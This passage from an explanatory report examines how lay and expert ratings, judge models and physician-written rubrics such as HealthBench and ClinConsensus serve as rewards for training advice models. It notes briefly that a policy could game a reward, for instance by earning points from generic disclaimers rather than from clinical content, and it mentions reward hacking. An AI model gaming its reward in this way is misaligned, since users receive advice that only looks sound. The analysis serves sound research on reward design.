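The questions were also general. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studied the same dataset, reproduces one about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Professional training can't help much with that. Experts might differ from lay raters more often, or at least for better reasons, on questions about drug interactions or pension transfers, but MultiPref can't show whether they do.

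### What lay raters miss

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested more directly whether raters notice factual errors. They chose 40 questions that need no special knowledge and had GPT-4 write twelve versions of each answer, some correct and others with deliberate mistakes of fact, spelling or grammar. Half the versions were about 100 words long and half were about 50. One version with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

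The raters were 377 crowd workers and 20 people whom Wu and Aji call experts, who held master's degrees from English-speaking countries but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. Wu and Aji converted the raters' choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess. The gap between two ratings gives an expected score, much as in the Bradley-Terry model. Counting ties as half a win, a long correct answer would score 59% against an equally long one with several major errors by the crowd's ratings, and 83% by the experts'. The crowd rated the long answer with major errors above a short correct one (1025 against 970), while the experts rated the short correct answer well above the long one with errors (1029 against 892).

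Raters may favour detail over truth partly because the question "which is better?" lets them. Wu and Aji therefore repeated the comparison with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. The crowd still gave almost the same accuracy rating to a short correct answer and a short one with major errors (963 and 955). This fits Xing's account of limited attention, in which a real difference has little effect on the labels if few raters notice it.

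In their overall choices, the experts favoured long answers less than the crowd or the judge models did. But when they judged helpfulness, they rated the long correct answer 229 points above the short correct one, compared with a gap of 62 points for the crowd. A developer who asks qualified people which answer is more helpful could still train a model to pad its advice. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are rough.

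### Whose advice lay people trust

People who need advice have the same difficulty as raters. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed UK residents 18 short legal problems about traffic, planning and property. Each came with a paragraph of advice from a lawyer or from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, and participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on it. Fifty participants who did not know the source rated the model's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. Another 78 people gave similar ratings (7.08 and 6.82). Fifty others, who saw the source above each text, rated the two about equally.

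In one case, a council had rejected a homeowner's planned metal fence. The model advised complying with the council and consulting a specialist. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, unless the property is listed or lies in a conservation area or national park. A reader who follows the model may give up a fence that the law allows, and a lay reader could not tell from the wording which answer to believe. Schneiders and colleagues did not check the accuracy of the advice, so their ratings measure how convincing it was. A reward built on such ratings would favour the model's style whether or not its legal advice was correct.

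The lawyers wrote more (170 words on average, against 124), so length does not explain the preference. The lawyers' language was also easier to read by a standard formula. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, or that lawyers hedge where models sound confident, but they did not test either explanation. The format was also unnatural for the lawyers, few of whom would normally advise a client in one paragraph.

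In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. Four physicians judged the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, which the researchers then sorted into high and low accuracy. In one of three experiments, 96 lay participants rated a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them.

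| Lay participants' judgement | Doctors' answers | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The participants rated the model's accurate answers somewhat above its inaccurate ones, so their ratings contained a little information about accuracy. But they trusted the inaccurate answers at least as much as the doctors' answers, and the small differences between the two were not statistically significant. Used as a reward, the trust ratings would do little to train a policy to favour a doctor's answer over a poor one of its own.

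The comparison is weaker evidence against lay raters than it first appears. Many of the doctors' answers on the website were hurried and hard to follow. Six other physicians, who rated the answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and the model's. Three of the original four, who did know the source, rated the model's answers lower on every measure. Some of the "low accuracy" labels may therefore reflect suspicion of AI, and developers who collect expert judgements would do well to hide each answer's source.

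The models in both studies are old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The lay participants would still struggle to judge a better model's answers, because they lack the relevant facts. Takayanagi and colleagues found a similar pattern in finance, where participants were more satisfied with the adviser whose advice was worse.

### Whose verdicts judge models resemble

Models do most of the scoring in training, so a developer who pays for expert standards needs a judge model that applies them. Jha had three open-weight models, two Qwen and one Google Gemma, judge 2,500 MultiPref pairs each. Each judge agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts' on the pairs where it gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. The gaps were 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. On a measure that included all the pairs, the gaps were between 2.2 and 4.3 points,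 and for two of the judges the data were compatible with no gap.

The judges' lean towards the crowd is small, and its cause is unknown. Jha mentions that open-weight models may have learned from crowd workers' preferences during training, but he could not check this. Other features of the set-up had much larger effects. For example, swapping the order of the two answers reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs. Still, a figure for how often a judge model agrees with humans is incomplete unless readers know which humans were asked.

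*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared a judge model with six medical experts. Each expert checked 200 exam answers against reference answers, and the judge model did the same under matching guidelines. With one outlying expert excluded, the experts and the judge agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.649 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

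A senior physician then reviewed 74 cases where the verdicts differed. The experts had tended to react to errors that mattered clinically or linguistically. The judge model relied more on overlap with the wording of the reference answer and often missed errors of context. Such a judge could pass an answer that repeats the reference and then adds a dangerous instruction. Many advice questions have no reference answer, so the judge model depends even more on the criteria it receives.

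### How far physicians agree

Experts disagree with each other, which complicates paying for their judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. Each verdict records whether an answer met one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 pairs of answer and criterion. Such disagreement is not unusual in medicine. Earlier research cited in the paper found that pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed 75.3% of the time.

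Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the verdicts by source. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of it, so few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than their colleagues. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, because answers meet some criteria more often than others. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%.

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers, since a good answer meets a criterion that a bad one fails. A rough calculation separates the two. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the probability that two physicians disagree about it. They disagreed about 22% of the time, so the variance within cases was about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement over the same case therefore accounted for around three fifths of all the variation, and most of the rest reflected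 differences between cases that physicians could agree on.

Because individual strictness plays a small part, replacing unusual physicians would achieve little. Removing the votes of the seven most extreme physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Adding physicians to each case could help more, depending on why they disagree. If 80% of physicians would accept an answer, a single physician accepts it 80% of the time and a majority of three accepts it 90% of the time. If only 55% would accept it, a majority of three accepts it just 57% of the time, and extra votes mainly show that opinion is divided. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so a disagreement was almost always one against one, and one cannot tell from the data whether it came from a careless vote or a real division of opinion.

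Rewriting the criteria looks less promising than the 15.8% suggests, because that figure concerns whether answers passed, not whether physicians disagreed. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement, which criterion was being judged explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation. Criteria that called for value judgements produced somewhat more disagreement than factual or procedural ones, but a model that included this feature and the lengths of the criterion and the answer explained only about 1%. The analysis covered just 34 criteria, all from HealthBench's consensus set, so a developer with vaguer criteria might gain more from rewriting them.

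Missing information was the clearest clue to why graders disagreed. In a separate process, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the uncertainty was purely medical, because the evidence itself is unsettled. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where someone could have removed the uncertainty by supplying missing context or clarifying an ambiguous phrase. The odds of disagreement in those cases were 2.55 times as high as with no uncertainty. Missing context alone had a weaker effect, with odds of disagreement 1.56 times as high as in conversations with enough context.

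Physicians can apparently agree that an answer handles an open medical question well, perhaps because they know the evidence is unsettled and expect the answer to admit it. When the patient's age or medication is missing, each physician may imagine a different patient. Still, the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The labels described whole conversations, while physicians judged individual answers against specific criteria, so finer labels might explain more. Nobody directly tested whether missing context causes disagreement by adding it to the same conversations and having physicians grade them again.

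Supplying context has a drawback that an agreement rate doesn't measure. Real patients leave things out, and a model trained only on complete questions gets no practice in asking for what is missing. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate of HealthBench's seven groups, at 30.0%. It may therefore be better to leave some questions incomplete and agree with the physicians beforehand on when the model should ask for more information and when it should answer without it.

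### What experts can put into words

No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so it cannot show whether physicians grade consistently over time. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence from another field. Nine experts from language research and the IT industry scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness, then rescored some of them about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, while 37.5% rose by a point and 25.0% fell by one. These percentages are all whole eighths, so the number of repeated scores may have been small. One-point shifts are less worrying than complete reversals, but one point can decide which answer wins in a preference pair.

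Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to explain their standards, then tried to get a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce each expert's scores. They edited selected parameters to give the model the expert's professional background, with or without the expert's stated criteria. Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 percentage points, and raised it for one. The model matched the experts' scores exactly most often on qualities it could judge largely from the proposal, such as technical validity (36%), and least often on innovativeness (4%).

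The result may mean that experts rely on knowledge they can't fully describe. But the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. The editing technique may also be a poor way to teach a small model a standard. In addition, the experiment measured how well a model copies scores, which is a different skill from giving good advice. The result is a reason to test an expert's written criteria against the same expert's judgements before using the criteria as a reward.

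*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of that kind with practising lawyers. For each of 30 tasks, such as explaining to a client what it may do between signing and closing a deal, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote versions at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers compared the versions in pairs and, separately, scored them against a rubric that legal experts had written for the task. The pairwise choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. The rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

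The gap became much wider once the judgements were pooled, because each task had about 51 comparisons, enough for a modest advantage per choice to add up. The combined choices had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order of the three versions, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores. Comparing also took the lawyers less than half as long as scoring with the rubric, and judge models showed the same pattern.

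The lawyers saw differences that their profession's own checklist did not record, so a rubric written by experts doesn't necessarily capture expert judgement. However, "quality" here means the level that the prompts aimed for. An experienced lawyer found these differences realistic, but the rubrics may have tested for content that all three versions contained. A developer also can't tell from a choice between two documents which clause was missing. Finally, the human judges were all lawyers, so the result doesn't show that lay raters would compare documents as well. In Wu and Aji's experiment, crowd workers overlooked major factual errors.

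### From a split vote to a confident score

A reward model has to handle disagreement among its raters, whether they are lay people or experts. Zhang and colleagues studied how standard training does this, using MultiPref and HelpSteer2, another preference dataset with three to five annotators per pair. Not counting pairs with only ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

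The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Differences over the right amount of detail appeared in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Factual errors or other defects appeared in 14% and 24%. Most outvoted annotators had apparently wanted a different kind of answer and hadn't made a mistake. A majority vote treats both differing preferences and mistakes as noise.

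Suppose three of four annotators prefer answer A to answer B. Developers commonly keep only the majority's label, which records A as the winner. The loss for this pair, −log σ(gap), keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so only the other pairs in the data and the limits of training hold the gap back. If training used all four votes, the loss for this pair would be lowest at a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, which gives A a 75% chance of being preferred, matching its share of the votes.

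Keeping all the votes didn't solve the problem in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both ways from Llama 3 8B, and both kinds scored contested pairs about as decisively as pairs on which annotators agreed. The researchers also tested whether a small gap between a pair's two scores could flag strong disagreement. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a contested pair has a smaller gap than an agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the standard reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

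A likely reason is that a reward model scores a new answer from its text alone. If most raters like detail, detail raises the score, and the text does not record how many people disliked it. A single number also can't distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the raters love and the other half reject. When GRPO rescales the rewards within a group, even a slightly higher reward for the answer most raters prefer can produce a full-sized update.

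Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a range of opinions for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a variance, so a divisive answer can have the same mean as a mediocre one but a larger variance. On MultiPref, it picked the preferred answer about as often as a standard model (66.4% against 66.3%). Its AUROC for spotting contested pairs rose from 0.458 to 0.615, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. A developer could use the model to flag contested answers, then send them back to experts or leave them out of training.

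One judge model that the researchers tested declared a winner about as often on MultiPref's contested pairs (73.8%) as on pairs where annotators agreed (73.1%). When annotators were divided and one answer complied with a request while the other refused, the model chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. Between two refusals, it preferred the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help, by 77% to 12%.

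In a separate test with ambiguous requests, the judge model gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked the user to clarify. These were general requests, and a rubric with a criterion for asking might well change the result. Without that criterion, a judge that scores this way would mark down the financial advisers' preferred reply to the retiree, which began with questions about his income and debts.

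## How developers turn expert judgement into a reward

A financial adviser who knows why the retiree's income and debts matter can build that knowledge into the reward in several ways. She can rate a sample of answers to train a model that predicts her ratings. She can also write criteria for this one prompt, or help write a single rubric that a judge model applies to every prompt about investments. The method determines how much of her time the developer has to pay for and how widely her mistakes affect the reward.

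| Method | The expert's work | The model's work | When the developer needs more expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a sample | Scores or compares some answers | Predicts scores for all the others | When the answers change in kind |
| Criteria for each prompt | Lists what an answer to that prompt must include and avoid | Checks every answer against the list | With every new prompt |
| Reusable rubric | Grades some answers and explains why | Applies the same few criteria to every prompt | When the subject changes |

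### Ratings for a model to imitate

The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, publishes treatment guidelines as decision trees. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) turned 55 of these trees, covering 17 cancers, into 16,000 multiple-choice questions. Language models wrote each question by inventing a patient who fitted one path through a tree and asking for the next step in treatment. The wrong answers came from the other endings of the same tree. Some questions were bound to be flawed, but there were too many for experts to read.

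Six people whom the paper describes as medical experts therefore scored a random sample of 500 on five criteria, each from 1 to 5: whether the patient was plausible, whether the question was clinically useful, whether the sequence of decisions made sense, whether the patient matched the path, and whether the answer marked as correct was right. The scoring guide's example of a 5 for plausibility is a 65-year-old smoker with weight loss, a persistent cough and lung cancer confirmed by biopsy. Its example of a 1 is a localised thyroid cancer treated with chemotherapy from the start.

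Li and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters to predict these scores. It had five outputs, called heads, one for each criterion, and training reduced the average squared error across them:

$$L = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(\hat{R}_i - R_i)^2$$

Here *R* is the expert's score and *R̂* is the model's prediction. If an expert gave a question 5, 4, 4, 3 and 5 and the model predicted 4.5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 4, the loss would be 0.3. The loss on validation data was 0.28 at the end of training, which corresponds to a typical error of about half a point. Whether that is small depends on how much the experts' scores varied. If they gave nearly every question a 4, a model that always predicted 4 would also have a low loss.

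The model then scored the 15,500 questions that no expert had scored, 31 times as many as the experts had. Four general-purpose models separately scored all the questions for clarity, consistency and other general qualities. Li and colleagues kept a question if its lowest score was above 2 and its average above 3, which left 7,747.

They used the scores to filter a test, not to train an adviser. A developer who wanted a reward would have experts rate answers instead of questions, then choose weights to combine the five predictions into one number. Accurate predictions are also harder to get in training, because the 500 questions were a random sample of the set that the model went on to score, whereas a policy's answers drift away from those that the experts rated.

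A gap in the experts' knowledge would affect their scores. Suppose none of the six knew that a certain drug is dangerous for patients with a weak heart. They would give high marks to questions that recommended it to such patients, and the model would learn to do the same. The validation error wouldn't reveal the problem, because it measures how far the model's predictions are from the same six people's scores.

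The Chinese company Baichuan used a learned model of expert preferences to train a medical model, described in *Baichuan-M1* (2025). The reward had two sources. For questions with a checkable answer, such as a diagnosis recorded in a textbook or case history, rules compared the model's answer with the known one. For the rest, Baichuan trained a reward model on preference pairs constructed to "impose expert priors in different domains", hoping to reduce reward hacking. The description of the reward model doesn't specify how many experts or pairs were used, or whether specialists chose the winning answers themselves or supplied principles that others applied. The paper is evidence that a developer found the approach usable, but it can't show how much the experts improved the advice.

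Only the last of Baichuan's three reinforcement-learning stages used the reward model. In the first, experts supplied only the correct answers. The policy wrote out its reasoning, and training favoured reasoning that made the correct answer more probable. For its next medical model, Baichuan-M2, the company built a larger verifier system in which one model plays a patient and another generates marking criteria as the consultation develops.

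Ratings take little expert time per item, but developers can't look up why a reward model trained on them gave an answer a low score. Using a separate head for each quality, such as clinical accuracy, helps somewhat because developers can see which quality scored low.

### Criteria for a single prompt

OpenAI's HealthBench required more work from its experts. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, summarises how OpenAI built it. Models generated most of its 5,000 conversations, some seeded from web searches or attempts to provoke bad answers, and OpenAI filtered them for quality. Then 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. If the physicians had split the work evenly, each would have covered about 19 conversations. GPT-4.1 is the judge model, and OpenAI checked its verdicts against those of physicians.

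The conversations cover seven themes, including emergencies, missing context and uncertainty. Each criterion also belongs to one of five axes, such as accuracy or completeness. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, reproduce criteria for one of the harder conversations. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has had a large bleed into a joint. The patient has received the missing clotting factor, but the swelling is growing and the blood pressure is falling. The criteria, in paraphrase, and the marks for one answer were:

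| Criterion | Points if met | Marks for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the clinician in the first sentence or two to call for emergency help | +10 | 0 |
| Fails to direct the clinician to emergency help | −10 | −10 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | 0 |
| Mentions giving fluids to support the blood pressure | +7 | +7 |

The answer came from DR. INFO, a clinical assistant made by the paper's own authors at the company Synduct. It discussed fluids and clotting factor but did not tell the clinician to call intensive-care staff or a rapid-response team, so it scored −3 out of a possible 25. An answer that only said to call the emergency team would have scored 10. A lay rater might easily prefer DR. INFO's longer answer to that bare instruction, but the physicians' weights give more points for getting help than for a fairly knowledgeable treatment plan. The points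 also depend on where the instruction appears. An answer that raised the alarm in its fifth sentence would avoid the penalty but miss the ten points.

As with the retiree's rubric, the judge model only has to check the answer against the list, and it can't reward anything the list omits. Some patients with haemophilia develop antibodies, called inhibitors, that stop replacement factor from working, and a bleed that continues after treatment is a reason to suspect them. None of these four criteria mentions inhibitors, so they give no credit to an answer that raises this possibility.

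HealthBench also counts points differently from the rubric formula applied to the retiree's question. It divides the total by the positive points available, so an answer loses points for a mistake but earns none for avoiding one. With the financial advisers' criteria, the good answer would still score 12/12, or 1, but the refusal would score 0 instead of 0.4. Answer A, which recommends the fund with a brief warning, totals −5. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a rule that turns negative totals into 0, so A would tie with the refusal. Answer D, which explains everything and then recommends the fund anyway, would score 4/12, or 0.33, and still beat the refusal. A developer training on these scores could keep the negative totals to separate A from the refusal, but would need a heavier penalty or a gate to stop D from beating the refusal.

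### What thirty criteria cost

Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba built a Chinese counterpart with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each. They chose 30 after a pilot in which most cases needed between 28 and 32. The physicians left out essential content with fewer criteria and included minor details with more. About 42% of the criteria apply to a single case, and many of these name a drug and its dose, a laboratory threshold or a guideline. The rest recur across cases and cover matters such as clear language and safety warnings.

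A total of 141 physicians worked on the cases. Writing an easy case took about 8 hours, a medium one 12 and a hard one 16, and independent review added 2 to 4 hours per case. For 900 easy, 800 medium and 800 hard cases, the total is 34,600 to 39,600 hours. Zheng and colleagues put the cost at around RMB 1.6 million, or only RMB 40 to 46 an hour. They call the cost an order-of-magnitude figure, and the hours are rounded too, so the real rate may have been quite different. At $100 an hour, the same work would cost $3.5 million to $4 million, seven or eight times as much as the preference-data contract that Lambert described as a smaller one.

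Training at this level of detail would be impractical without a judge model. If a policy generates eight answers to each case, grading them takes 240 verdicts per case and 600,000 for one pass through the set. At a minute per verdict, physicians would need 10,000 hours.

Physicians' own answers to the cases fell well short of what physicians demand. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians from leading hospitals to answer 285 of the cases, and other physicians marked the answers. On average, the answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Two groups of physicians also marked answers from 11 language models to 250 cases, and judged that they met 51% and 54% of the criteria. The comparison is rough because the samples of cases differ, but a reward based on these criteria would probably score a current model's answer higher than a hospital doctor's.

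The physicians may have left out things that patients need. They may also have written what a doctor normally says in a consultation, while the people who wrote the criteria had a day or two for each case and listed everything that could be relevant. In the second case, the reward would train a policy to include more than a good doctor would. Zheng and colleagues checked that their main score measured more than length. They also found that models met the recurring criteria, such as disclaimers and general safety checks, 60.2% of the time, but met the criteria about a case's clinical content only 38.8% of the time. A policy in training could therefore earn reward more easily from the generic points than from the medical ones.

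The criteria carry equal weight, so an omitted emergency warning costs as much as an unclear sentence. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work. Their main score does try to exclude answers that collect a few scattered points. An answer that meets *s* criteria receives

$$\frac{\max(0,\; s - 9)}{21}$$

so it earns nothing below ten criteria, the average for the physicians' own answers, and full marks at thirty. This makes sense in a test, but as a reward it would hide progress. Answers that met two criteria and nine criteria would tie at zero. In 160 of the 2,500 cases none of the models reached ten, and a policy of similar ability would usually have nothing to learn from there. A plain count of criteria would at least rank its answers.

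### Tests that become training data

Other fields now have the same kind of expert-written criteria. Qualified professionals wrote the tasks and criteria for Scale AI's PRBench (2025), which covers law and finance. NVIDIA's ProfBench (2025) covers physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Its tasks resemble the reports a specialist might prepare from a set of documents, so PRBench is closer to the advice a client might ask for.

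HealthBench, ClinConsensus, PRBench and ProfBench were all built as tests, but their criteria can also mark answers during training. Gunjal and colleagues later trained some of their models on part of HealthBench, using the physicians' criteria as the reward. Zheng and colleagues have published their 900 easy cases with all 27,000 criteria, so other developers could train on those in the same way.

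Zheng and colleagues kept their test difficult by discarding cases on which current models scored above 50%. A training set, however, needs some questions that the policy sometimes answers well, because otherwise its group of answers will contain few good examples to reinforce. Once a developer has trained on a set of criteria, a high score on the same set no longer shows much about the quality of the advice. Developers therefore have to hold back some prompts for testing, preferably with criteria written by other experts, because physicians who share a habit or an oversight would reproduce it in both sets.

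### Training the judge on expert verdicts

Experts can also improve the judge model. Physicians in the ClinConsensus project decided whether answers from a range of language models met their criteria. Zheng and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 52,209 of these verdicts, then compared it with two groups of physicians on 82,500 verdicts about answers from 11 other models.

The measure of agreement was macro-F1, which averages a grader's scores for identifying the criteria an answer meets and the criteria it misses. A perfect score is 1.

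| Judge | Agreement with first group | Agreement with second group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 0.844 | 0.808 |

The two groups of physicians agreed with each other at 0.772 on average, less than the trained judge agreed with either group. This is possible because slips and personal habits in individual verdicts partly cancel out over tens of thousands of examples. It doesn't mean that the judge has more medical knowledge than the physicians. The test appears to have used the same 250 cases as the training, with answers from different models, so the judge may have learned how physicians apply these particular criteria and could do worse on new ones.

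GPT-5.1 was much stricter than the physicians and marked only 36.9% of the criteria as met. Uniform strictness would matter little in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward. But physicians agreed least about answers that were broadly plausible but did not state an emergency threshold or a limit on medication. If a judge model accepts only explicit statements, the policy will learn to spell out everything, including what a physician would consider understood.

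### One rubric for every prompt

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) say in *ConRub-Med* that involving physicians in every prompt is costly, and they have language models write the criteria instead. Other developers still use experts but reuse their work. ClinAlign (Lyu and colleagues, 2026) starts with rubrics that clinicians have refined and, according to Zhu and colleagues, distils them into general health principles that apply to new questions.

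Bansal and colleagues at the American investment company Vanguard described a similar process in October 2026. Their policy only rewrites search queries. A fixed search system then finds passages, and a fixed language model writes the answer. This made the reward easier to study, because only the rewritten query could change what the system found.

Bansal and colleagues began with about 100 pairs of questions and rewritten queries, chosen to include changed and unchanged questions, and successful and failed searches. For each pair, an expert saw the passages found with the query and graded from 0 to 2 how well they answered the question. The expert then explained the grade by scoring the query on four qualities: whether it kept the user's intention, named the important people, places or terms, was specific enough, and was cleanly written.

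Those qualities became the rubric's four weighted criteria. The judge model receives the question, the query and a short description of what earns each mark. Once the rubric is written, the only cost of applying the expert's judgement is running the judge model.

Before training, Bansal and colleagues compared the judge's scores with the expert's grades to check that the judge separated strong queries from weak ones and ranked them as the expert had. They describe the grades as held out, but the examples in the judge's instructions came from the same 100 pairs, so the check was not clearly independent. They give no figure for the agreement between judge and expert, and 100 pairs are too few to estimate it precisely. If the judge had matched the expert on 80 of them, its true rate of agreement could plausibly lie between 71% and 87%.

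They then trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters on 79,000 questions. The reward combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of the search results, and the rubric counted for 15%, 30% or 45%. On about 9,000 other questions, the system found an answer as often as shown here:

| Reward used in training | In the top 3 passages | In the top 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting, the user's own words | 71.9% | 83.3% |
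| Binary, answer found or not | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Graded search results | 71.9% | 82.0% |
| Graded results with 15% expert rubric | 74.0% | 83.9% |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 6% is the rubric reward's gain over the binary reward. The gain over searching for the user's own words was 2.1 percentage points for the top three passages and 0.6 for the top ten. The comparison with the binary reward is also slightly unfair, because only training with the graded rewards replaced groups of answers that had all scored the same.

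The last two rows give a cleaner comparison. Adding the rubric barely changed how often rewards varied within a group, yet only the runs with the rubric produced better queries than no rewriting. The rubric therefore seems to have helped by favouring better queries. Changing its weight hardly affected the top-three results, which stayed between 73.6% and 74.0%. Two judge models that had no access to the rubric also rated the final answers slightly higher, at about 7.55 out of ten against 7.43.

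The binary reward seems to have failed mainly because questions were too easy, although hard questions are the usual example. Bansal and colleagues found that the reward varied within only 6.5% of groups and that all eight queries failed in 18.3%. If both figures describe the same kind of sample, all eight succeeded in about three quarters of groups, so most of the wasted computation went on questions that could not separate a good query from a very good one.

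The graded pairs and the training questions came from Natural Questions, a public collection of questions that people had typed into Google, and none of the training used financial documents. Bansal and colleagues used general-purpose criteria for the pilot and intend to replace them with specialists' criteria in an expert field. The experiment supports the claim that about 100 graded examples can yield a useful rubric. It doesn't show whether the same method can capture a financial adviser's knowledge, because judging whether a passage answers a general-knowledge question takes no financial training.

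Some loss is likely, because reusable criteria can record what experts consider important but leave many of the facts to the judge model. A rubric for the retiree's prompt can require an explanation of the fund's daily reset, but a rubric for every investment question can only include something like "explains features of the product that the client may misunderstand", which leaves the judge to identify the reset as one of those features. A developer might use the general rubric for routine questions and pay for individual criteria where a missed fact would do serious harm.

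### Who counts as an expert

The six experts behind MedGUIDE were aged 24 to 28. One was a third-year medical student, and the others came from biology, stem-cell research, epidemiology and statistical genetics. They could probably check whether an invented patient matched a written guideline, which takes careful reading. But judging whether a cancer patient's history is realistic, or whether a decision is clinically important, requires experience treating such patients.

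Zheng and colleagues use "clinical experts" to mean licensed physicians. Attending physicians at large hospitals wrote most of the cases, and 19 more senior colleagues checked samples of that work. Someone other than the writer reviewed every case. But 80 of the 135 physicians who wrote or marked answers to set the pass threshold were residents, doctors still training in a specialty. A developer may reasonably use residents for routine verdicts and specialists for disputed ones, but the term "physician-labelled" doesn't show which of them gave a verdict.

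Professional qualifications are also limited to particular countries. Zheng and colleagues gave their authors a bank of 73 general criteria, one of which prioritises Chinese guidelines, then East Asian ones, then European or American ones. An answer that relies on an American guideline could lose a mark under that criterion but not in HealthBench. The problem is at least as serious in finance and law, since a British pensions specialist knows little more than a lay reader about American retirement accounts. A developer therefore needs experts licensed where the users live, or separate criteria for each country.

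### Conflicts of interest

Experts may have a stake in the answer. An adviser who earns commission may sincerely believe that the products that pay commission are suitable, and a physician who consults for a drug company may think of its drug first. If such an expert chooses between pairs of answers, the bias is hidden in the reward model's parameters. Written criteria can still be biased, but the bias is easier to find because other people can read a criterion such as "recommends an actively managed fund" and object to it.

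A rubric can still favour a commercial interest through what it leaves out. For example, it might reward a clear explanation of a fund's past returns but omit the fund's fees, and each criterion would look reasonable. A reviewer who checks only the existing criteria would miss the omission, so it helps to ask an adviser with a different employer to write their own list before seeing the first. Developers can also record how experts earn their money and keep them from judging answers about products they sell.

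Companies that test their own products face the same difficulty. Ravichandran and colleagues reported that their assistant scored 0.68 on HealthBench's hard conversations, against 0.46 for GPT-5. They may be right, but they were testing their own product, so the claim needs an outside check. Zheng and colleagues, who work for Alibaba, included its Qwen models among the 11 they compared. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first, so the ranking gives no sign that they favoured their employer. But the judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which may have been biased towards a model from its own family. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the marking with their physician-trained judge, two of the top three models stayed in the top three.

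The criteria in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues concerned search queries, so Vanguard's interest in investment products had little opportunity to influence the experiment. Such an interest could matter more if an investment company used the same process to reward advice about which fund to buy.

### How an omission spreads

Suppose one adviser in five doesn't know that leveraged funds reset daily. If a different adviser writes the rubric for each prompt about these funds, about 20% of the rubrics will omit the reset. The other 80% will still train the policy to explain it, and the policy may then also explain it when answering the prompts whose rubrics omit it.

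If a single adviser writes one rubric for all prompts, there is a 20% chance that the reward omits the reset on every prompt. With a panel of three, if any member who knows about the reset can add it to the rubric and the members' knowledge is independent, that chance falls to 0.2³, or 0.8%. But three advisers who learned the business at the same firm may share the same gap, which could bring the chance back close to 20%. For a small panel, differences in training and employer can matter more than an extra member.

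Bansal and colleagues warn that any bias or blind spot in a small group's judgement can pass into the trained model. They recommend checking the rubric again whenever the subject, the documents or the panel changes. If the original panel regrades the answers for this check, it will miss the same facts it left out of the rubric. People who had no part in writing the criteria therefore have to do the regrading, and they need to see whole answers so that they can object to something the rubric doesn't cover.

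## How regulations and written policies become a reward

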